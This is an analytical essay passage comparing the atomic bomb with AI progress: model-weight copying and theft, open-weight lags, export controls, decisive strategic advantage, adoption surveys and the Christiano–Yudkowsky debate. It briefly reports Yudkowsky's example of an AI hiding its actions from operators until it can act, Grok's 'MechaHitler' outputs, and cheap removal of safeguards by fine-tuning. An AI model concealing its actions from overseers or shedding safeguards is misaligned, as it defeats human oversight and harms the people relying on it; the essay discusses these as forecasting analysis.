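Bomb designers also economised on their scarce input. After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, suggested using the uranium meant for Little Boy in several bombs of the more efficient Fat Man type. Wellerstein recounts that General Groves, the project's head, refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible. But physics limits how little material a bomb can use. Even if the Natural Resources Defense Council is right, good designs reduce the IAEA's quantities by at most a factor of about eight. At Ho and colleagues' rate, AI developers cut the compute needed for a given capability by that factor in fourteen months, and nobody knows where the reductions will end. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the minimum compute for human-level ability may be very low.

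### Copying a model

A trained model's weights are a large file. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as by far the largest model that anyone can download. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them takes about 37 minutes over a 10-gigabit data-centre connection and about six hours over a fast home connection.

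Stolen model weights are worth more to a thief than stolen bomb plans, because the weights are the finished product, while someone with the plans still has to build the factories. The thief does need chips to run the model. Holding 2.8 terabytes of weights in memory takes about twenty chips with 141 gigabytes each. That is expensive for one person, but a company or government could easily afford it. Chip controls can stop a thief from running a model on a huge scale, but they probably can't stop the thief from running it at all.

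Companies that publish a model's weights can't take them back. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous material. They conclude that because controlling the spread of released models is nearly impossible, governments should concentrate on norms of behaviour, such as a US-Chinese agreement to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Their argument doesn't rule out controls on models that haven't been released yet, and they accept that restricting compute can limit who builds the most advanced models.

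Methods spread as well, through papers, staff who change jobs, and the knowledge that something works. Even an important new method can spread within months. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published both the model's weights and an account of how it was trained.

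### Months behind the leaders

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a good measure of how long a lead lasts because they show when an ability becomes available to everyone. Many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI (2026) compared them with the leading closed models on its broad capability index, and its *Open-weight models* reports separate results for cyber skills and for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate for the same generation of models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives an estimate from the British government's AI institute.

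| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, broad index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Council on Foreign Relations, quoting DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Semafor, reporting the British institute | Best open-weight models, cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
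| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth. Developers can prepare for a test whose questions are public, even without meaning to. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Companies also choose which results to publish. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

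Even a single index can support two estimates of how far open models trail the leaders. Epoch AI found a lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. The highest score on the index rose by 12 points in the ten months to September 2026, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right because the leaders' scores rise in uneven steps, so the leaders may have been at the open models' level only four months earlier.

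All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A company that keeps its best model private for several months has a longer lead than the table shows, and a company that made a sudden gain might well keep it secret.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and thinks the lead may be growing because American companies are using AI to speed up development of their next models.

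### What export controls reach

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Klyman and Piliero point out that the chip designer Nvidia repeatedly got around the restrictions. DW (2026) reports that China was once as much as five years behind the United States in leading AI and is now a few months behind. It also reports that Chinese companies responded to the chip restrictions by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. The controls have not kept China years behind, but they may still have slowed it, since without them it might have caught up completely.

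In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could switch the models off because it keeps their weights private and customers use them over the internet. An order like this can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and it has no effect on a Chinese developer.

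China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

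If a Chinese laboratory made a sudden gain, the government could use these rules to hold back the new model before its release and keep the weights in the country, much as the US government could order an American company to withdraw a model. Either government would have to act before the weights left the laboratory, whereas the IAEA would usually have weeks or months to notice that a country was turning civilian material into a bomb.

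### One model, a hundred thousand copies

Easy copying shortens a monopoly, but it also makes a sudden gain more powerful while the monopoly lasts. In 1945 the United States had to produce more fissile material in enormous factories for every additional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* cites an estimate that each one cost about $25 million to manufacture, only roughly a 75th of the cost of the whole project. A company with a new AI model, by contrast, can run as many copies as its chips allow, starting the same day.

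A rough calculation shows how many that could be. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model uses N parameters for each token and trains on D tokens, then approximately:

training compute = 6 × N × D operations

compute to write one token = 2 × N operations

The chips that trained the model can therefore generate about three times D tokens in the time that training took. Suppose training took 100 days and used 20 trillion tokens. In another 100 days, the same chips could generate 60 trillion tokens. One copy running continuously at 50 tokens a second generates 432 million tokens in that time, so the chips could run about 139,000 copies at once. These inputs are invented, and real systems would run fewer copies because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. For comparison, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of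 the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the United States built about 66,500 nuclear weapons in 68 years.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI concerns how long a breakthrough takes to reach full strength. After 1945 this took years, which gave other countries time to respond. With AI it could take days, but only for someone who has the chips. A rival that stole the weights but had a hundredth of the chips could run about 1,400 copies of the model instead of 139,000. Each copy is less dangerous than a nuclear weapon, and even 139,000 copies may achieve very little if the model is a mediocre researcher.

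### The American monopoly

Aschenbrenner's case for racing to build superintelligence rests on the military advantage he expects from it. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls this advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the strongest version of such an advantage a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination.

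The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for just over four years, from the Trinity test to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano says a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was probably decisive, though he guesses that two years would not have been enough. He also thinks the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb but chose not to. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, recommended a preventive attack before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal.

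The size of the American stockpile makes a decisive advantage hard to believe in for most of that time. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives these figures:

| Year | Weapons | Total yield, in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180,000 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 million |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 million |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 million |

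Some published tables give higher numbers, including 235 weapons for 1949, but they show the same slow start. The whole stockpile of 1947 had about a tenth of the tonnage that Allied aircraft had dropped in the European war, and Germany had kept fighting under that bombardment until armies occupied it. (Tonnage is a crude comparison, because one large explosion wastes much of its energy on whatever is nearest.)

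Several of Christiano's readers thought the United States couldn't have won quickly if it had tried. Its bombers were slow and propeller-driven, and new jet fighters might have shot many of them down. Much of the Soviet bomb programme was in places the Americans didn't know about. The Soviet army could also have responded by invading Western Europe. One reader cited a claim that the United States had barely a dozen weapons in 1948 and that most were unusable for lack of maintenance. The readers gave few sources, and the official figures contradict that number for 1948, though it fits 1947. But their main point is sound, since a country with 13 bombs and vulnerable bombers can't count on disarming a continental power. The monopoly also didn't prevent the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

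Another reader questions whether the nuclear case is special, since four years' progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking, given to one side, might also have decided the Second World War. If so, four years is a very long lead in any important weapon, and the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence of what a sudden jump adds.

The Americans had enough nuclear weapons to do terrible damage by 1949, but their monopoly ended that year. They hadn't known how long it would last. According to one of Christiano's readers, some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb. A government that expects its monopoly to last that long has little reason to start a war in the first few years.

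Moral and political restraint mattered too. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives this as the reason the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. The effects of restraint and of the shortage of bombs are hard to separate, because nobody knows what American leaders would have done with a thousand bombs in 1946. An AI monopoly could test restraint more severely, because much of the moral objection to disarming rivals would disappear if the leading country could do it without killing anyone.

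### Spies and other shortcuts

Soviet spies at Los Alamos, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of Fat Man, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. This probably saved the Soviet Union a year or more, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. In AI, the equivalent of the plutonium is a trained model's weights, which a spy could steal by copying files.

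Bostrom compared how far apart the two superpowers were in six technology races of the Cold War:

| Technology | Gap between the first superpower and the second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

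The median gap is 20 months. He concluded that strategically important technologies typically have gaps of a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff would last but shorter than a slow one. One project would therefore probably finish a fast takeoff before the next began, while several projects would go through a slow takeoff together.

Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and both were spending heavily to catch up. The other nuclear powers took much longer. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and North Korea in 2006. The AI gap of four to eight months is at the short end of Bostrom's list, and it is the lead that the top developers have over anyone who can download a model and pay for the chips to run it. If a sudden gain in AI spread at the same speed, the first developer's monopoly would last less than a sixth as long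 as the United States' nuclear monopoly did.

### Could a lead of months be enough?

Bostrom argues that a short lead could be decisive if AI speeds up its own research. He imagines a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to finish. If a rival starts six months later, the first project reaches superintelligence three months before the rival gets to the faster stage, even though the two projects overlap.

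IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that a small lead could grow quickly once one side has automated AI research. That side could then interfere with its rivals' projects and build an economic and industrial advantage before a military one.

The rival doesn't have to fall further behind in time for this to happen. If two developers follow the same exponential curve and one started earlier, the leader's advantage is:

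2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In Alexander's example of a fast takeoff, China is six months ahead of the United States one evening and has fusion power and starships by the next morning. He doubts this could happen while compute often limits AI progress.

Stealing a leading company's model weights can let a rival catch up after a single jump in capability, but it helps much less if the leader's progress keeps accelerating. If a company finds a method that puts it five years ahead, with no further speed-up, a rival that steals the weights a month later has caught up. But if the company's AI is doubling in ability every month, the stolen model is already only half as good as the current one, and the rival has to start improving it or steal again. A rival with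 as many chips as the leader might stay a month behind, but one with a tenth as many could run only a tenth as many automated researchers and would probably fall further back.

Chips are therefore most useful as a chokepoint when a small lead is most dangerous. Restricting them can't prevent the theft of a finished model, but it could largely determine who can keep up once AI does the research. A government that wants a decisive lead has a reason to restrict its rivals' chips, and one that fears anyone having such a lead has a reason to limit everyone's, including its own.

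Even then, the leader would face rivals with nuclear weapons, which the United States did not in 1945. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles at the start of 2026. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff might open dangerous periods of vulnerability, but point out that testing a breakthrough and building it into military plans takes far longer than making it. A leader who ordered a disarming strike would have to trust that an untested AI had made no mistakes, since a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's cities.

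The prospect of a decisive lead could also provoke an attack on the country that expects to get it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the two assumptions that usually justify a race: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that, on those assumptions, racing makes war between great powers more likely, because a government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless has a strong reason to stop the project first. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project from spies, but it was allied with the United States at the time, and Oak Ridge was far beyond the range of its bombers. Large data centres are as hard to move as Oak Ridge was and much easier to find, and both Russia and China have missiles that can reach them.

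## Does it matter that a bomb does one thing and AI does many?

This difference matters a good deal for how suddenly AI could change the economy, and less for how suddenly AI itself could improve. A bomb has its full effect the first time anyone drops it. AI has thousands of possible uses, and people have to find, test and pay for each one. But many of those uses depend on the same few models, so a much better model could improve them all at once.

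### The "anti-analogy"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI in a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They think the bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion made success unmistakable and because the bomb had immediate effects, helping to end a war and then changing world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property.

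Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that these people were thinking of different kinds of work, since AI becomes useful for some kinds much earlier than for others.

The people running a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have no way of knowing when they had finished, even if they had defined AGI. If AGI means AI that outperforms people at most paid work, nobody can test for it in a laboratory, because the answer depends on what people allow AI to do. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, however capable it is, if society won't let it run experiments on patients. If AGI means a high score on some set of tests, developers can reach it with a model that has little practical use.

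This is a fair description of AGI, but the bomb was unmistakable largely because it was so powerful. A reader of Grace's work on nuclear weapons pointed out that one suspected North Korean test was too weak to identify from its seismic waves, and could have been either a nuclear bomb that fizzled or a tunnel full of ordinary explosives. When Fermi's pile went critical, only his instruments showed it. If AI has a similar threshold for improving itself, a company could cross it without its customers noticing.

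Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement will lead to an explosion in AI capabilities, but they admit they could be wrong, and that it might then cause some sudden changes in AI's impact. They want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They think the label "AGI" can't serve as one, because AI could meet a definition of AGI while still being far from improving itself, or could be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

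The claim that AI's effects will be slow rests on the history of general-purpose technologies, which find uses across most of the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and because laws and habits had to change. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. The bomb needed very little of this adaptation. It took years to build up an arsenal, but an air force could use each new bomb without changing how the rest of the country worked.

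### A quarter of American businesses

Surveys from 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article on Goldman Sachs's analysis of the Census data, reports that the share was 25.0% by December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, it was above 60%.

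The Census Bureau's figures on AI use from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones, because the Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Adoption seems to have sped up slightly, judging by businesses' forecasts. In the first half of 2025 it rose about as much as they had predicted, but the latest figure is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

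Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on what a survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work by then. Evidently, many employees had started before their employers did. Estimates from surveys of individuals also differ. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly, while the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share who had used it for work in the past week at 39.2%.

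How much people use AI matters more than whether they use it at all. The figures below all come from the same quarterly survey of working-age Americans. The first two rows are from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), and the other two are from the FRED Blog.

| Measure | Around the third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
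| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Working hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring an economic effect, though it relies on people's guesses about their own time. The share of working hours saved rose by about a third of a percentage point a year. If that continues, AI will save a tenth of all working hours in about 23 years, or in about eight if the share grows by a constant percentage instead. Over the same period, AI went from failing to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad to winning one, but none of these figures changed as abruptly.

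AI has not caused sudden mass unemployment either. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. A separate count of announced job cuts attributed to AI peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Neither count includes jobs that companies stopped filling. Lichtenberg also reports that Goldman Sachs thinks a wave of layoffs is delayed rather than cancelled. The bank estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022, so building AI has so far had a larger measured effect on American hiring than using it.

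*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology they are adopting. It also argues that AI should be compared with smartphones and search engines, which spread within years, and that a change can begin slowly and still be unlike any earlier one. The first point is sound, since low adoption in 2026 doesn't limit what AI will be able to do in 2030. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about when AI will affect the economy, and that depends in large part on institutions.

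### Who has to adopt AI first?

In 2025, Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's longer paper setting out their view. Alexander and his colleagues expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that earlier calculations about slow adoption would no longer apply.

The reply also questions whether adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a tool for predicting sepsis that worked well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They argued that such failures make people in high-stakes fields cautious. The reply argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to buy a specialised tool. In one study the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. In another,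 the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

The 2026 survey is less favourable to this argument. Only 10.4% of licensed practical and vocational nurses use AI at work, according to Equitable Growth. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants the figure is 16.8%, although a standard estimate based on the content of their jobs predicts 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes appear to slow adoption in jobs like these. Professionals who can decide how they work may adopt AI very quickly, but many people don't have that freedom.

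The reply's better argument is that the world can change quickly without most of the economy adopting AI. The AI Futures Project cares mainly about three groups of users: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations, know how to use the technology, and can use a new model as soon as they have it. Later evidence fits this argument well. In 2026, Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about twelve times as fast, while across the whole American workforce it saved about 2% of working hours. The average effect on the economy can therefore stay small while AI greatly speeds up the work of the people who build it.

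Alexander and his colleagues suggest that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles to transforming the world, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that AI can improve itself enough to become superintelligent, and nobody knows whether AI research is above the threshold for that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect self-improvement to run into limits on computing power, on data that developers can collect only from the real world, and on researchers' willingness to explore unfashionable ideas.

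Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability, how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, how much it can change its surroundings. People decide how much power an AI has when they give it money, access to machines or permission to act without supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under supervision because accidents are bad for business. The distinction does not apply to a bomb, whose only capability is to destroy whatever is near it.

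The AI Futures Project's reply opens with a counterexample. In 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abuse. The company briefly took Grok offline and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. One case doesn't show that companies are usually this careless, but it does reveal a weakness in relying on people to choose well. Thousands of organisations make the choice separately, and the most reckless may do the most harm.

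The two sides agree about sudden jumps more than their reputations suggest, and neither predicts one like the jump in explosives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander and his colleagues agree, writing that "there are no discontinuities in our model". They compare their forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but would be a terrible place to ski. The two sides disagree about how steep the curve will be and whether people outside the AI companies will have time to react.

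### Why nobody built a feeble atomic bomb first

A technology can also develop gradually because people buy its early, inferior versions. Grace argues that critical mass ruled out any such version of the atomic bomb. Even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and had spent a little on weapons every year, she thinks they would at some point have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

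She explains the economics by comparison with toothpaste. If shops sold toothpaste only in large buckets, people would buy a bucket and think it good value. If shops also sold small tubes, the bucket would look like a bad deal. Nuclear weapons were available only as a large purchase, which may help explain why the United States spent so much on them at once.

The reader who objected that weak nuclear weapons exist, citing the Davy Crockett, also cited bombs made with plutonium from ordinary power reactors. Such a bomb may fizzle but could still do great damage in a city, which is why studies of nuclear terrorism consider it.

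Grace's defender preferred to measure bombs by power per unit of weight, and the Davy Crockett was not weak by that measure. Its projectile weighed about 35 kilograms and had a yield of 10 tons of TNT, nearly 300 times its weight. The defender added that it matters more whether a weak bomb would have been much easier for the United States to make. If it would have been just as hard, its existence makes no practical difference.

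Judging by the Manhattan Project's budget, a cruder bomb would have been nearly as hard to build. Most of the money went on fissile material, and a bomb that fizzles contains roughly as much of it as one that works. Design took only a small share, so simplifying it would have saved very little. The project couldn't have used plutonium from power reactors, because none existed yet. The low-yield Davy Crockett entered service in 1961, after many years of work on making warheads smaller.

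The project also passed up a chance to build a weak atomic bomb, because nobody wanted one enough to pay for it. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the production reactors would make their planned gun-type bomb fizzle. They abandoned that design and worked on the harder problem of compressing the plutonium with explosives.

AI, by contrast, is useful at many levels of capability. Millions of people use models that are well behind the best, and a company with a slightly worse model can still sell it at a lower price. Income from weaker models then helps to pay for stronger ones, whereas the United States could not have funded Oak Ridge through sales of failed bombs.

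### What a precursor earns

Christiano uses this difference to argue against sudden gains. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argues, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train a less capable one that would still transform the world, and earned six months of "absurd profits". Investors want those profits, so they fund the intermediate systems, and the final system is a smaller advance over earlier ones.

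In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system will usually come before the final one, but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. He argues that a precursor might contain 19 of the 20 important ideas and still lack most of the final system's ability, and that even a small difference in ability can matter enormously. In his example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will probably wait, while one that can hide everything can act.

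He asks where the company is that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. He also says there was no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions, "let alone a preatomic bomb". His example from AI is DeepMind's AlphaFold. The first version was a clear precursor of AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

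These cases have different causes, so they support only limited conclusions about AI. There was no preatomic bomb because a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass. Amazon and Bitcoin are valuable partly because so many people already use them, so a rival with nearly the same ideas may end up with almost nothing. AlphaFold 2 is closer to the example Yudkowsky needs, since scientists had a standard of accuracy below which a prediction was of little use to them. AI could suddenly become useful in any field with a similar standard. But standards differ between fields, so a general model will probably meet them at different times.

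Christiano replied that he was predicting what a precursor could do, and had no strong view on how much of the technology it would contain. If some system could improve itself beyond anyone's control in a day, he expects that a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. He agrees that a single project can go from broken to working when somebody adds one missing trick, but he doesn't expect this of the leading projects, because they have already found the easy tricks.

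Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed testing their views with a bet on Codex, the coding model that OpenAI had just released. The bet would have been on whether its income followed a smooth curve, but they didn't settle how to measure that. Christiano thought Codex was still useless in practice. He guessed that its income would soon reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

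Starting from $10 million in 2021, Christiano's rule gives $160 million in 2025. That December, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after general release. Coding AI as a whole therefore earned many times what his guess for Codex would suggest, which suggests he underestimated how fast the change would come. But as he expected, worse coding assistants had come first and found paying customers.

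Yudkowsky also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow. He notes that people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. But he draws the opposite conclusion about danger, because he expects the world economy to stay roughly on trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy, when there will be no time left to adjust.

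Low adoption figures therefore can't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor or Yudkowsky is right, since both sides expect them. The figures fit Christiano's forecast less well. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and an AI that saves American workers 2% of their time falls far short of that. His forecast could still come true, but adoption would have to speed up a great deal before AI became so powerful that adoption no longer mattered.

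Slow adoption could even make a later change more abrupt. Christiano said a fast takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Capability would have built up unused, and its effects would arrive together. This is closer to the situation in hospitals, courts and government offices, where a change in the rules could release several years' worth of improvements at once. It doesn't describe the leading AI companies, which use their own models heavily.

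### When many uses share one model

AI's many uses can make its overall progress smoother. If AI improves medicine in one year, translation in the next and accounting in the year after, the total rises fairly steadily even if each field moves in jumps. But this works only if the fields improve at different times, and they may all jump together when they rely on one model.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose AI has n equally important uses, and that the yearly gain in each varies by the same amount. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their gains are unrelated and 1 if they always rise together. Then:

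variation in the average gain = variation in one use × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Average progress across a hundred unrelated uses varies only a tenth as much as progress in a single use. If progress in each pair of uses has a correlation of 0.5, the average varies 71% as much, and adding a thousand more uses would barely reduce that. A long list of uses is therefore weak evidence that AI's progress will be smooth, and a forecaster also needs to know how strongly progress in those uses is correlated.

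In mathematics, one model has produced many gains. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

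The most important detail is that OpenAI used single prompts. Once it had a good enough model, it could try thousands of problems for little more than the cost of running the model, without the separate research programme that a team of mathematicians would usually need for each one. Outsiders had no access to the model, so they saw hundreds of results appear in one day.

The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, but this doesn't show that its ability jumped, because a slightly weaker model might have managed 8%. To measure a jump, one would have to compare its success rate with that of earlier models on the same 4,000 problems. OpenAI chose when to publish, so the single release date may have little to do with how quickly the model improved.

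Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate. A computer can check many proofs, a failed attempt harms nobody, and mathematicians can use a correct result without a regulator's permission. If a model designed 372 promising drugs, each one would still need clinical trials.

Benchmark results suggest that AI's abilities are loosely linked. Ho and colleagues could describe models' results on 38 benchmarks fairly well with a single capability score, which would be hard if skills at different kinds of tasks were unrelated. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped during 2026 while the broad index of capabilities rose much more gradually, so a new model can be far better at one kind of task and only somewhat better at the rest.

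Workplace use of AI also links fields. Equitable Growth reports that over four-fifths of occupations have reached an adoption rate of at least 20%, as have over two-fifths of individual job tasks. If a company upgrades a popular model, people in most occupations get the improvement straight away without adopting anything new, whereas nuclear weapons had no comparable set of users.

For now, though, most of this use is shallow. Fewer than 3% of tasks are ones where at least half of workers use AI, and no task has more than 70% of workers using it. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

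As a rough calculation, suppose a new model doubled overnight the time AI saves, from 2.2% of American working hours to 4.4%. At the recent pace of about a third of a percentage point a year, that would be a little over six years of progress in one day. If the saving had been growing by a constant percentage, it would be about four years. Either would be a large jump for the economy, but less than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

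A larger jump would require people to use AI for much more of their work, and so far they have learned to do that gradually. The survey found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, apparently because they have spent time working out what it is good for. Users don't automatically gain that experience when they get a better model.

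The AI Futures Project points out that AI is already easy to fit into many jobs because people can work with it much as a lawyer works with a paralegal. If a future model could learn a job by itself, as a new employee does, employers in many occupations could start using it at about the same time, without redesigning the work first. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents will become "drop-in replacements" for workers. If they are wrong, AI's many uses would multiply its effects instead of slowing them, except in jobs where the obstacle is a privacy rule or a legal requirement, which no improvement in the model can remove.
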